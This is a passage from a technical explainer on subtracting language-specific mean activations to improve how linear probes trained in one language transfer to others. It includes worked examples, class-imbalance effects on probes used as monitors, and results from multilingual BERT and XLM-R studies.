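# Subtracting language-specific mean activations to improve cross-lingual probe transfer

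## What is a cross-lingual probe, and how can it fail?

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether a statement is true, from a language model's internal activations. Researchers use probes to find out what information those activations contain, and some propose using them as safety monitors that flag harmful requests. Most probes are trained on English because labelled examples are mostly in English. A cross-lingual probe is trained on text in one language (the source language) and scores text in another (the target language), where it often makes more mistakes.

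Per-language centering is a simple repair that computes the average activation for each language and subtracts it before the probe scores an input. Whether it is worth doing depends on how much of the lost accuracy it restores, and on whether removing language information also removes part of the concept the probe is meant to detect. Judging either usefully requires knowing why the probe failed, because a probe can fail in a new language in at least three different ways, and subtraction is an obvious fix for only one of them.

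### Activations, layers and probes

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every vector using information from earlier tokens. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba often used in this literature, has 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers. An activation is a token's vector after a given layer.

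A sentence has many tokens, but the probe needs a single vector. Researchers usually use the activation of the last token, because the model has processed the whole sentence by then. The alternative is to average the activations of all the tokens. The choice matters more across languages than within one. In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to pick out questions that a model cannot properly answer, such as questions with a false premise. Probes that used the average scored 0.7 percentage points lower than last-token probes when tested in their training language (86.1% against 86.8%), and 4.5 points lower when tested in another language (79.5% against 84.0%).

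Take an invented case. Someone collects a thousand English statements, half of them true ("Bangkok is the capital of Thailand") and half false ("Bangkok is the capital of Vietnam"), runs each through the model, and saves the last-token activation at layer 19. The probe gives each activation h the score

w·h + b

where w is a list of weights as long as the activation and b is a single constant. Multiply each number in h by its weight, add up the products, add b. Training, usually by logistic regression, searches for the w and b that push true statements above zero and false ones below it. Zero is then the threshold, and the probe labels as true whatever scores above it.

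Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, called the concept direction, which here runs from false towards true. Moving an activation along w changes its score, while moving it at right angles to w does not. Because 3,584 weights are more than enough to fit a thousand examples by chance, only accuracy on statements outside the training set is a meaningful measure of the probe's performance.

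To test the probe on Thai, we translate the statements, run the translations through the same model, and score their activations at the same layer with the same w and b. The probe is not trained on any Thai examples. Xiao and colleagues ran this kind of test with eight languages, training a separate probe for each language at each layer and testing it on all the others. In Qwen2.5-7B, transfer was worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19. Even at the best layer, the English probe's accuracy fell from 89% on English to 79% on Khmer.

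How well a probe transfers also depends on the model and the training language. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), the share of successful probes barely fell across languages in the Llama models but fell drastically in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), grammaticality probes trained on English still worked to some extent even in Japanese and Chinese, while probes trained on other languages transferred less well.

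### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of statements that fall on the correct side of the threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one, and it does not depend on the threshold. An AUROC of 1 means every true statement scores above every false one, 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 0 means every false statement scores above every true one. The two measures can differ widely, as this example of eight statements with made-up scores shows.

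| Statement | English | Thai, every score 6 lower | Thai, order lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| True 1 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| True 2 | 4 | −2 | −4 |
| True 3 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| True 4 | 1 | −5 | −1 |
| False 1 | 2 | −4 | 2 |
| False 2 | −1 | −7 | −3 |
| False 3 | −2 | −8 | 3 |
| False 4 | −4 | −10 | −2 |
| Accuracy at threshold 0 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

In English, one false statement scores above zero, and in one of the sixteen true-false pairs the false statement scores higher than the true one. If every score drops by 6, the probe labels every statement false, so its accuracy is no better than guessing. The AUROC stays the same because the order of the scores hasn't changed, and moving the threshold from 0 to −6 restores seven correct answers out of eight. In the last column, no threshold gives more than five correct answers.

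*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), a paper on medical classifiers, criticizes AUROC in general because it depends only on the ordering of scores and so doesn't measure calibration. Someone who reports only AUROC will miss a misplaced threshold that makes a deployed probe useless, while someone who reports only accuracy may mistake the threshold problem for missing knowledge.

### Offset, turned direction, weak encoding

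The middle scores in the table show an offset. Thai activations have a different mean from English ones, and part of that difference lies along w, so every Thai score shifts by about the same amount. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found a similar pattern with a harmfulness direction extracted from ten well-resourced languages. Harmful prompts scored lower in languages such as Swahili and Khmer, but the AUROC stayed above 0.85 in most languages, and one or two labelled examples per class from the target language were often enough to find a better threshold. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026), which studies classifiers that pass uncertain cases to a human, recommends setting the hand-over threshold separately for each language and never on pooled data.

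In a bachelor's thesis, *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference*, Ramos Fernandez (2026) trained probes to tell whether one sentence follows from another. In Tiny Aya, a model built to be multilingual, transferred probes often did worse than always guessing the most common answer. Two more training passes on target-language data recovered much of the lost performance while barely changing the direction of the probe's weights (the cosine similarity between old and new weights never fell below 0.998, where 1 means the same direction). This is roughly what we would expect if the problem were mostly an offset. It isn't proof, because the retraining did not isolate the constant from the weights, and when activations are far from the origin, even a tiny rotation of w can shift every score.

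Truth may also lie along a different direction in Thai. A probe trained on Thai would find it, but the English w points the wrong way. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example with activations of three numbers and a read-out that uses only the first. In English, the true claims sit at (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0) and the false ones at (−2, 1, 0) and (−2, −1, 0), so the first number separates them. In Arabic, the true claims sit at (4, 7, 0) and (6, 7, 0) and the false ones at (4, 3, 0) and (6, 3, 0). The second number now separates them perfectly, while the first is 4 or 6 for both true and false claims. Subtracting the Arabic average, (5, 5, 0), changes the first number to −1 or 1 for both, so the read-out still can't separate them without a rotation.

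A probe can even do worse than chance if the direction that separates the classes turns between languages. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements in layers 4 to 10, so true statements almost always scored below false ones. That test changed the type of statement rather than the language, but the same reversal is geometrically possible in Thai.

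The model may also barely encode truth in Thai, in which case no direction works. This problem and a badly turned direction would both produce scores like those in the last column of the table, so the English probe's scores alone aren't enough to distinguish them. A second probe, trained on Thai activations and tested on unseen Thai statements, provides the missing comparison. Its accuracy is the in-language accuracy, and the English probe's accuracy on Thai is the transfer accuracy. High in-language accuracy with an AUROC near 0.5 for the English probe suggests a turned direction. If both probes are near chance, weak encoding is the more likely explanation.

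Ahmad and colleagues made a similar comparison on 1,500 claims in eight languages, using the model's own true-or-false verdicts instead of a transferred probe. Llama-3B's verdicts on Arabic claims had an AUROC of 0.523, hardly better than guessing, while a linear probe on the activations reached 0.871. On average across eight models, they attributed 0.026 of the AUROC gap with English to weaker encoding and 0.021 to the read-out. Most real failures probably combine both causes.

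Without a probe trained in the target language, we can only guess why a cross-lingual probe fails. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) uses an English probe for unsafe prompts to score centered activations in other languages, and treats lower confidence as a sign of "language specific representational siloing". Centering can rule out an offset between languages as the cause. But confidence would also drop if the other language encoded the distinction along a different direction or encoded it only weakly, and a linear map can help only with a different direction.

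A probe can also fail in the language it was trained on. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained probes for subject-verb agreement in seventeen languages and tested each one in its training language. Four scored below the chance accuracy of 0.5: Arabic (0.497), Turkish (0.493), Urdu (0.433) and Hindi (0.375). The model may encode agreement weakly in these languages, or the 180 training examples per language may have been too few for them, though Basque reached 0.755 with only 163. In either case, a transfer accuracy for Hindi means very little in that experiment, because nothing shows that this kind of probe can work in Hindi.

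High scores also need checking. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, applied an English harmfulness probe to nine other languages. Its AUROC in Amharic was 0.977 when the harmless examples were ordinary instructions, but 0.561 when they were worded like harmful requests. In French, it fell only from 1.000 to 0.993. A probe for truth could have the same weakness if the false Thai statements differed in style from the true ones. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe with what the input text alone predicts. Under that comparison, some claims from four influential probing studies, one of them about truth, held up, but the wording of the inputs largely explained others.

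### The share of the gap recovered

To compare repairs across languages and layers, it helps to express the gain as a fraction of what there was to gain:

(corrected − uncorrected) / (in-language − uncorrected)

Suppose the English probe labels 70% of Thai statements correctly, centering raises that to 82%, and a probe trained on Thai reaches 88%. Centering has then closed 12 points of an 18-point gap, or two thirds. The gap is measured against the Thai probe on Thai, not the English probe on English. The fall from 89% to 79% for Khmer does not by itself measure transfer loss, because Khmer questions may be harder for any probe. Published figures do not always follow this convention. Ahmad and colleagues report that their own method closes 75% of the gap, but they mean the AUROC gap between English and the other languages.

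The ratio is unreliable when the gap is tiny. If the Thai probe reaches 87% and the English one reaches 86%, a half-point improvement closes 50% of the gap. With 1,200 test statements, each accuracy has a standard error of about one point. Scoring the same statements before and after the correction removes some of the noise, but a half-point gain would still mean a net increase of only six correctly classified statements.

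It can also exceed 1, because another probe can beat the in-language one. For Thai in Qwen2.5-14B, Xiao and colleagues used a linear map to move the Thai activations into the Chinese part of the space, and a Chinese probe then gave their best result (88.31%), ahead of Thai's own probes. A poorly trained Thai probe would also inflate the ratio for every correction. Garg uses a ratio of the same form, with a floor and a ceiling in place of the two accuracies, and warns that too low a ceiling inflates it. Garg also drops the ratio when the floor is well below chance. If the English probe starts at 20% on Thai because its order is reversed, and a correction lifts it to 50%, the formula gives 44% of the gap recovered (with a ceiling of about 88%), even though the probe is only at chance.

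A pure offset between languages creates a gap in accuracy but not in AUROC, so a correction that removes the offset completely will not improve AUROC. Results should include the raw scores as well as the ratio.

### Distant is not the same as low-resource

A low-resource language has little text for a model to train on. A distant language differs a lot from English in grammar and often in script. People confuse the two because many languages are both. Aziz and colleagues classify languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Languages above 1% are high-resource, those from 0.1% to 1% are medium, and those below 0.1% are low. Thai, Arabic and Hindi are medium, and Khmer is low. Japanese is high-resource but about as distant from English as any language.

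In the Ramos Fernandez experiments, Japanese fit worst with the other languages, even though it made up 1.8% of Tiny Aya's training data, compared with 1.7% for Spanish and 1.6% for Dutch. The amount of training text therefore cannot explain the poor fit, but the result doesn't separate the effects of script and grammar.

Rahbar tried to measure the effect of distance directly, using syntactic distances from URIEL, a database of language features. Transfer accuracy fell with distance (a correlation of −0.66), but so did the accuracy of the in-language probes (−0.74), and the four that failed were among the five most distant languages. Leaving those four out halved the variance that distance explained. It also narrowed the range of distances, which weakens a correlation regardless of probe quality. Rahbar concludes that the design cannot separate how much of the decline is due to the languages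 and how much to the probes.

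## What does subtracting a language's mean do to a linear probe?

Per-language centering changes thousands of numbers in each activation, but a linear probe reduces them to a single score. For a fixed probe, centering shifts that score by the same amount for every input in a given language.

### The procedure

1. Choose a layer and a way of pooling the tokens. The language means must come from the same layer and the same kind of pooling as the probe's inputs.
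2. Run a sample of texts in each language through the model and average their activations, which gives one mean vector μ per language. The sample needs no labels, but it should not contain the test items. Xiao and colleagues used the training split, about 480 questions per language in one experiment.
3. Identify the language of each new input. In an experiment the dataset supplies this. A deployed probe needs a language detector, which Xiao and colleagues suggest for the linear maps they also tested. If the detector mistakes Thai for Indonesian, the input gets the wrong correction.
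4. Subtract that language's mean from the activation.
5. Score the result with a probe that learned from centered activations in the source language.

Mean shifting adds μ_en − μ_th to each Thai activation, which moves the Thai mean onto the English mean and leaves the English probe and activations unchanged. *Looking for Clues of Language in Multilingual BERT to Improve Cross-lingual Generalization* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) tests both mean subtraction and mean shifting on multilingual BERT, an early multilingual model from Google, under the names "zero-mean" and "mean difference shift".

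For a linear probe trained on one language, the two give identical scores. Suppose training on raw English activations produces weights w and a constant b. Centering the English activations first moves the whole cloud of training examples without changing its shape, so training finds the same w, and the constant becomes b + w·μ_en to make up for the move. (This is exact as long as the training penalizes large weights but not a large constant.) A centered Thai activation then scores

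w·(h − μ_th) + b + w·μ_en = w·(h + μ_en − μ_th) + b

and the right-hand side is the score that the original English probe gives to the mean-shifted activation.

An easy mistake is to center the Thai activations but apply the original English probe with its old constant. This omits w·μ_en and can leave the threshold further from the correct value than it was before centering.

### Why centering amounts to a new threshold

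The central fact about centering is a derivation and needs no experiment. Multiplying out the score of a centered activation gives

w·(h − μ) + b = w·h + (b − w·μ)

The term w·μ is the same for every text in the language. Subtracting the mean therefore lowers every score in that language by w·μ, which has the same effect as moving the threshold from 0 to w·μ. A Qwen2.5-7B language mean contains 3,584 numbers, but it affects the probe's scores only through w·μ, so any part of μ at right angles to w makes no difference, however large.

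Subtracting a language's mean shifts all of its probe scores by the same amount, so their order and the AUROC within the language stay the same. Accuracy can rise or fall, but it can't exceed what the best single threshold for that language would give. Someone with labelled examples in the target language could look for that threshold directly, as Aziz and colleagues did for harmfulness. Centering estimates it from unlabelled text, which is the method's main attraction and also the source of its main weakness.

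### Where the equivalence breaks down

The derivation assumes that w is fixed and that no nonlinear operation comes between the subtraction and the score. Both assumptions fail in some published work on centering.

Centering can change w when the probe is trained on several languages at once. Suppose the training set mixes English and Thai, and a larger share of the Thai statements are true. The direction from English to Thai then helps to predict truth, and training will put some weight on it. Centering each language beforehand removes the difference between the language means, so training produces a different w. The new w can rank statements differently, so AUROC may rise or fall.

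Normalization after centering also breaks the equivalence, because subtracting the mean can then change the order of a probe's scores, which it cannot do without normalization. Suppose a probe reads only the second number of the activations (10, 2) and (4, 1.5). The first activation scores higher, both before and after we subtract a language mean of (7, 0). If we scale each activation to length 1 without centering, the scores are 0.20 and 0.35, so the second scores higher. If we center first, the activations become (3, 2) and (−3, 1.5), and scaling them gives scores of 0.55 and 0.45, so the first scores higher.

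Retrieval by cosine similarity, which matches each text to the one whose vector makes the smallest angle with its own, includes the same scaling, but centering and mean shifting affect it differently. Liu and colleagues used both to find translation pairs in the BUCC2018 development set. For German, the score was 75.6 with raw vectors, 71.1 after centering and 76.9 after mean shifting. For Chinese, the scores were 66.0, 59.9 and 66.9, in the same order. Their explanation is that an estimated mean always contains some error, which changes a vector's direction more after centering because centering makes the vector shorter. An error of length 0.5 at right angles to a vector turns it by about 3 degrees if the vector has length 10, but by 14 degrees if it has length 2.

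Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026), in *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?*, combined all three complications in a study of models that turn recorded speech into vectors. Their probe averages the vectors over a recording, normalizes the result, maps it linearly into the space of a text model, and picks the English sentence with the highest cosine similarity. In one test, they trained a shared probe on all languages but one and tested it on the language left out, with and without centering each language on the mean of its own training recordings. On a corpus with many speakers, centering closed the gap between the shared probe and single-language probes for two models (w2v-BERT 2.0 and MMS-1B). It closed part of the gap for models fine-tuned on transcription and had little effect on the rest.

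These gains don't contradict the derivation, because the threshold wasn't the only thing that changed. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the new weights from that of the normalization or the cosine step.

Shifting the inputs to a nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can change its scores in almost any way, including reversing their order. For example, if a probe squares its input, the values −2 and 1 score 4 and 1. Subtracting −2 from both values gives 0 and 3, which score 0 and 9.

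The same is true of edits made inside the model. In their transfer experiments, Liu and colleagues changed the activations at one layer and let the later layers process the result. They fine-tuned the model on centered English for the zero-mean version but didn't change the training for mean shifting, so the two versions produced different models. Both improved part-of-speech labelling in most of the languages, but only the zero-mean version improved average performance on dependency parsing, the task of finding which word depends on which.

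### A worked example

We can work out what centering does to a fixed linear probe from its scores alone. Suppose that English positives (say, true statements) score +1 on average, negatives score −1, and the threshold is 0. Scores in each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The probe then makes a mistake only when a score is more than two standard deviations from its class average in the wrong direction. This happens 2.3% of the time, so accuracy is about 98%.

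In the target language, everything is the same except that each score is 3 higher, so positives average 4 and negatives average 2. Nearly every score is above zero, so the probe labels nearly everything positive, and accuracy on a balanced test set is about 50%. The mean activation of a balanced sample of target texts has a score of 3. Subtracting it returns the class averages to +1 and −1 and accuracy to 98%.

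The AUROC is 0.998 with or without the offset. A random positive scores 2 points higher than a random negative on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of about 0.71 (0.5 times the square root of 2), so the positive scores higher 99.8% of the time.

Centering leaves a fixed linear probe's AUROC unchanged only when the AUROC is computed within one language. Suppose we compute a single AUROC over equal numbers of English and target-language texts. Before centering, English positives score around 1 and usually rank below target-language negatives, which score around 2, so the pooled AUROC is only 0.77. After centering, it is 0.998. If centering appears to improve a fixed probe's AUROC, the AUROC most likely compares texts across languages.

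### The class-balance problem

The example worked because half of the sample behind the language mean was positive. With a share π of positives, the mean of the target-language sample scores

3 + π·(+1) + (1 − π)·(−1) = 3 + (π − ½)·2

The 3 is the language offset, which we want to remove. The rest comes from the mix of classes in the sample, and subtracting the mean removes that as well. In general, centering makes every score too low by (π − ½) times the gap between the class means (2 here). If most of the sample is negative, the scores are too high instead.

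| Positives in the estimation sample | Positives centre on | Negatives centre on | Missed positives | False alarms among negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.98 | −0.02 | under 0.1% | 48% |
| 10% | 1.8 | −0.2 | under 0.1% | 34% |
| 30% | 1.4 | −0.6 | 0.3% | 12% |
| 50% | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2% | 2% |
| 70% | 0.6 | −1.4 | 12% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 0.2 | −1.8 | 34% | under 0.1% |

At 90%, the positives centre on 0.2 and the probe misses about 34% of them. The first row shows a problem for probes used as safety monitors. Suppose the English probe and the English mean come from a balanced dataset, while the target language's mean comes from ordinary user traffic, of which 1% is harmful. The monitor would then flag nearly half of all harmless messages in that language.

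Centering can even lower accuracy. If 90% of the test set is also positive, the probe without centering gets 90% right by classifying every example as positive, while the centered probe gets 69%.

The formula contains ½ because half of the English sample was positive. In general, if the positive share is π_en in the English sample and π_t in the target sample, the displacement is (π_t − π_en) times the gap, provided the gap is the same in both languages. If both samples are 90% positive, the displacement is zero because the errors in the two means cancel.

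*SPDIM* (Li, Kawanabe and Kobler, 2024) proves a similar result for EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. EEG signals differ between people and between days, much as activations differ between languages, and a standard remedy is to re-center each person's data. (The features are covariance matrices, so re-centering uses a geometric form of subtraction.) In the paper's model, a re-centered feature depends on the example's label minus the class shares in that person's data. Re-centering therefore makes people's data comparable only if they all have the same class shares. When the shares differ (label shift), re-centering can make a classifier worse.

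Research on image classifiers shows how large the damage can be. Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which subtract a stored mean from each feature and divide by a stored standard deviation. People often adapt such a network to new images by recomputing these statistics on those images. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (Burns and Steinhardt, 2021) illustrates the danger with two classes centred on −2 and +2. If seven eighths of the new data belong to the negative class, the overall mean is −1.5. Shifting that mean to zero moves the negative class to −0.5, close to the threshold, which matches the result of the formula above.

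They then tested recomputed statistics on corrupted photographs from ten classes. Accuracy rose from 72.3% to 83.6% when all ten classes were present, but fell below 50% when only one was. When they left the last 16 of the 37 normalization layers unchanged, accuracy stayed high even with a single class, which suggests that the mean carries more class information in deeper layers. It is unclear whether language models follow the same pattern, but researchers tend to apply probes to layers where the concept is easy to separate.

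Subtracting the mean of an unbalanced sample hurts accuracy on the more common class. In *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) recomputed the normalization statistics on a batch from a single class, and the network then did very badly on that class. The mean of such a batch is the centre of the class, so subtracting it removes what distinguishes the class from the others. In the worked example, subtracting the mean of a sample containing only positives would centre them at 0, and the probe would miss half of them.

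Vianna and colleagues respond to class imbalance by updating only the features that vary little with class. No equivalent precaution exists for a linear probe. Only the mean's component along the probe's weight vector w affects its scores, and class imbalance shifts that component too. Centering without that component would leave the scores unchanged.

The practical effect of a moderate imbalance is less clear. Chu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rectifying Geometric Misalignment*, removed EEG trials from one of two classes until it was 0.1 to 0.4 times the size of the other. Re-centering lost substantial accuracy at every ratio, and the losses at 0.4 were about as large as at 0.1, although the formula predicts roughly half the displacement at 0.4. They measured these losses against a different kind of network that used no re-centering, so class imbalance may not explain all of the loss.

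The simplest way to avoid the problem is to give every language's sample the same class shares. Translating one labelled dataset usually achieves this, because a true statement stays true when translated. If labels are available in the target language, averaging the two class means instead of all the texts puts the threshold midway between those means, whatever the class shares are. If only the shares are known, the formula gives the correction, using the gap measured in English.

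Translation does not help when the label depends on the model's own behaviour. *Shared Doubt* (2026) studies probes that estimate whether a model's answer is correct, so the share of positives is the model's accuracy, which varies by language. The probes' calibration in a new language depended more on the difference in model accuracy than on linguistic distance. The same difference would affect centering. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly in English and 50% of the translations, centering raises the target-language scores by 0.6 in the units of the worked example, and the probe accepts 21% of the wrong answers as correct instead of 2%.

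Li and colleagues, and later Chu and colleagues, learn an extra correction without labels, adjusting it until the classifier is confident about each example while its predictions as a whole still cover both classes. For a probe with one threshold, this would roughly mean finding the sparse region between two clusters of scores. In the EEG experiments of Chu and colleagues, the correction beat standard re-centering by more than 15% on one dataset, using only the 32 most recent examples at each step. It seems less likely to work for a monitor with 1% positives, because the second cluster would barely be visible and the requirement to cover both classes favours an even split.

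Even a correction that removes the offset perfectly may not maximize accuracy on imbalanced data. When negatives are rare, a probe is more accurate if it favors the positive class. *Adaptive Test-Time Personalization for Federated Learning* (2023) gives a one-dimensional example in which moving the normalization mean away from the value that would align the data improves accuracy. In the worked example with 90% positives, the most accurate threshold on the raw target scores is about 2.7, slightly below the midpoint of 3. Centering on a sample with the same imbalance would put the threshold at 3.8.

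### Choosing the estimation text

A language mean reflects the mix of classes in the sample texts, along with anything else those texts have in common. Any difference between the source and target samples that lies along w affects the probe's output.

Random error in the estimated mean is a minor problem. In the worked example, scores in a balanced sample have a standard deviation of about 1.1, so the standard error of the mean is 0.11 for 100 random texts and 0.05 for 480, compared with a gap of 2 between the classes. Liu and colleagues averaged over about 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language, far more than is needed to set a threshold. However, a larger sample reduces only random error and does not correct the bias from using the wrong kind of text.

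Differences in topic between languages can cause misclassifications even when the class shares match. Burns and Steinhardt describe a negative class made up of two equal clusters, at −9 and −1, with the threshold at 0. If the cluster at −9 grows to three quarters of the class, the class mean falls from −5 to −7. Restoring the old mean adds 2 to everything, which moves the cluster at −1 to +1, on the wrong side of the threshold. The cluster at −9 could be false statements about medicine and the other false statements about geography, with more medicine in the Thai sample than in the English one.

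Liu and colleagues averaged over all tokens, so long articles counted for more than short ones. That suits a method that edits every token, but a probe that reads the last token of each text needs a mean of last tokens. English sentences usually end in a full stop and Thai sentences usually don't, so part of the offset between their last-token means may come from punctuation. Centering can remove that part too, as long as the sample texts end in the same way as the texts the probe will score.

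Chat models wrap each message in a fixed template, and the last token often belongs to the template rather than to the message. A mean computed from bare sentences would then come from a different token than the one the probe reads. It is safest to use the same template for training the probe, estimating the means and scoring new inputs.

Using text from a single source per language, such as one website or one translator, is also risky because the effects of the source can't be separated from those of the language. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier had this problem with Bible recordings that had one speaker per language, so each language mean was also the mean of one voice and one recording setup. Centering removed all of these together, but probes still did far worse on held-out languages than probes trained on the same language, so a simple offset doesn't fully explain the gap.

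Parallel data avoids most of these differences, since the topics match and the lengths are similar. But it isn't strictly necessary, since Xiao and colleagues got similar results in the upper layers they tested using means from questions that weren't translations of each other.

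## Do languages differ in activation space mainly by an offset?

Centering can repair a fixed linear probe only where target-language scores have shifted but kept their order. We would expect that pattern if two languages differed in activation space by one constant vector. Tests since 2019 support only a weak version of this idea. Language means differ, and in the middle layers of the best-studied model the activations spread around those means in similar ways, but a constant vector does not account for all the differences between languages.

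### The additive hypothesis

The hypothesis treats an activation as a sum:

h = a + m

Suppose a text's activation is the sum of a language component a, which is identical for every text in a language, and a language-neutral component m, which carries the meaning and is identical for a text and its translation. The average over many texts is then a plus the average of m. Differences in topic, such as rain in one sentence and taxes in the next, mostly cancel out in this average, while whatever all the sentences share remains. This likely includes the effect of frequent function words such as "the" and "of".

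Each language mean still contains the average of m, which cancels in the difference between two language means only if both samples have the same content, as translations do. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025), which uses language means to control a model's output language, therefore computes them from a corpus with the same texts in every language. It also subtracts the average of all the language means from each one, assuming that this average represents content. This subtraction makes no difference to a linear probe trained on one language, because it shifts every language's mean by the same vector.

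The hypothesis that languages differ only by an offset is easy to falsify. It implies that the vector from a sentence to its translation is the same for every sentence, and that centered activations from two languages have the same distribution, so no classifier could tell them apart. Few people would expect this to hold exactly, since translation also changes the wording and the number of tokens. For that reason, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes the differences between translations of the same maths problem as "language-associated variation" rather than pure language. It is more useful to measure how much of the difference between languages remains after subtracting the mean.

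### Tests in multilingual BERT

Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, represented each sentence by the average of its token activations and computed the average difference between the German and English vectors over 5,000 sentence pairs. They then added this difference to each English vector and looked for the nearest German sentence. In all but the lowest layers, this was the correct translation more than half the time, whereas random guessing would succeed 0.02% of the time. English–Russian and Hindi–Urdu gave similar results. Accuracy fell in the last few layers, possibly because predicting words requires language-specific information there.

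This is good evidence that an offset exists, but nearest-neighbour search can succeed even when the true step for a given sentence is quite far from the average step, as long as no other German sentence is closer.

Libovický, Rosa and Fraser then tested centering more systematically in *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) and its longer successor, *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020). They estimated each language's mean from about 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. For the retrieval test, they took 3,000 sentences available in Czech, English, French, German, Hindi and Russian, and used cosine similarity to find each sentence's translation. They compared centering with a linear map into the English part of the space, fitted on 500 to 3,000 sentence pairs per language.

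The table shows the 2020 results, averaged over all 30 language pairs. XLM-R is a larger multilingual model, DistilmBERT is a compressed version of multilingual BERT, and UDify is multilingual BERT fine-tuned for grammatical analysis. The last column is the gain from centering divided by the gain from the map.

| Model | Raw | Centered | Linear map | Centering's share of the map's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
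| Multilingual BERT | 77.6% | 83.8% | 98.3% | 30% |
| XLM-R | 88.3% | 92.3% | 99.6% | 35% |
| DistilmBERT | 60.0% | 77.0% | 98.0% | 45% |
| UDify | 31.4% | 56.4% | 90.6% | 42% |

If languages differed only by an offset, centering would do as well as the map, but it achieved less than half of the map's gain in every model. The comparison is a little unfair to centering because the map was fitted on text prepared for the same evaluation campaign as the test sentences, while the means came from Wikipedia. A fitted map can also give less weight to directions that don't help with matching.

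Liu and colleagues found that centering lowered retrieval scores on one dataset, while mean shifting raised them. On Tatoeba, a collection of translated sentences, the effect of mean shifting varied widely between languages. It helped in eight of eleven languages, raising the score from 64.1 to 67.5 for Spanish and from 13.7 to 17.5 for Thai. But it lowered the score from 34.8 to 31.4 for Hindi, from 63.6 to 59.4 for Russian, and from 61.0 to 51.5 for Vietnamese. If languages differed only by an offset, shifting by the correct amount would make retrieval perfect. For these three languages, either the estimated means were poor or the difference is more than an offset.

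Libovický and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to identify which of 73 languages a sentence was in. With multilingual BERT, centering reduced its accuracy from 96.0% to 85.3%. In 2019, they had reported a much larger drop, from 91.9% to 28.5%. The later, smaller drop is probably more reliable, and at first sight it seems to count against the additive hypothesis.

However, this test can't detect differences other than those between means. If every language has exactly the same mean and the same number of training sentences, no set of weights gives one language a higher average score than another. A linear classifier trained in the usual way then ends up guessing (1.4% accuracy with 73 languages), however much the languages differ in spread or orientation. An accuracy of 85.3% therefore suggests that the subtraction left some difference between the means, perhaps because the centroids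 were not the exact averages of the vectors the classifier received. With static word vectors, which assign each word one fixed vector, centering reduced accuracy from 99.5% to 2.3%, which is chance for 44 languages. Testing whether languages differ mainly by an offset would require a nonlinear classifier.

The word-alignment task was to match each word in a sentence with its translation, again by cosine similarity. For all five language pairs, multilingual BERT did better than FastAlign, a statistical tool trained on a million additional sentence pairs. For English–German, its F1 score (which penalizes both missed and false matches) was 0.767, against 0.741 for FastAlign.

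This shows that words and their translations have similar activations, but it isn't evidence for an offset. Libovický and colleagues consider their matching algorithm unaffected by centering and report no centered scores. Centering does change cosine similarities unevenly, but the offset probably matters little here because all the candidates for a match come from one sentence in one language. Even a fitted linear map improved F1 by only 0.005.

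### Changing the language of the output

Retrieval measures where activations lie but doesn't show whether the model uses the offset. Liu and colleagues tested this by editing activations inside multilingual BERT. They entered a sentence, added α(μ_target − μ_source) to every token's activation at one layer, and let the remaining layers predict the tokens as usual. Here α scales the shift, and α = 1 is ordinary mean shifting.

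Many predicted tokens switched to the target language, often as word-for-word translations, even for low-resource languages such as Swahili and Urdu. A larger α switched more tokens, and a negative α kept the output in the source language. Tokens from a third language never appeared. The difference between two language means therefore affects the model's predictions, and the effect is specific to those two languages.

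If languages differed only by an offset, adding the full offset (α = 1) should produce complete translations. In one example, Liu and colleagues entered "The girl that can help me is all the way across town" and shifted the activations towards French at layer 10. With α = 1, the output was "girl qui can help me est all la way across town". Only function words changed, as we would expect if they dominate a language's mean. With α = 3, the output was mostly commas.

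Translation scores were low at every setting. From Swahili to English, BLEU-1 (roughly, the percentage of output words that also occur in a reference translation) was 6.3 at α = 1, 7.5 at α = 2 and 6.5 at α = 3. An earlier version of the work, *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2020), got its best results with α = 3 at layer 11. Needing such an exaggerated shift counts against the exact hypothesis, but not decisively, because the model had already processed the original words and had only one or two layers left to change its predictions.

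### The shapes of 88 languages in XLM-R

The most detailed study of what remains after subtracting the mean is by Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*. They used the base version of XLM-R, which has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. The study covered 88 languages, with about 262,000 token activations from web text for almost all of them. For each language and layer, they computed the mean and the directions in which activations vary most around it, keeping enough directions to cover 90% of the variance (a median of 335). The mean and these directions define a subspace, which can be pictured as a flat sheet passing through the mean.

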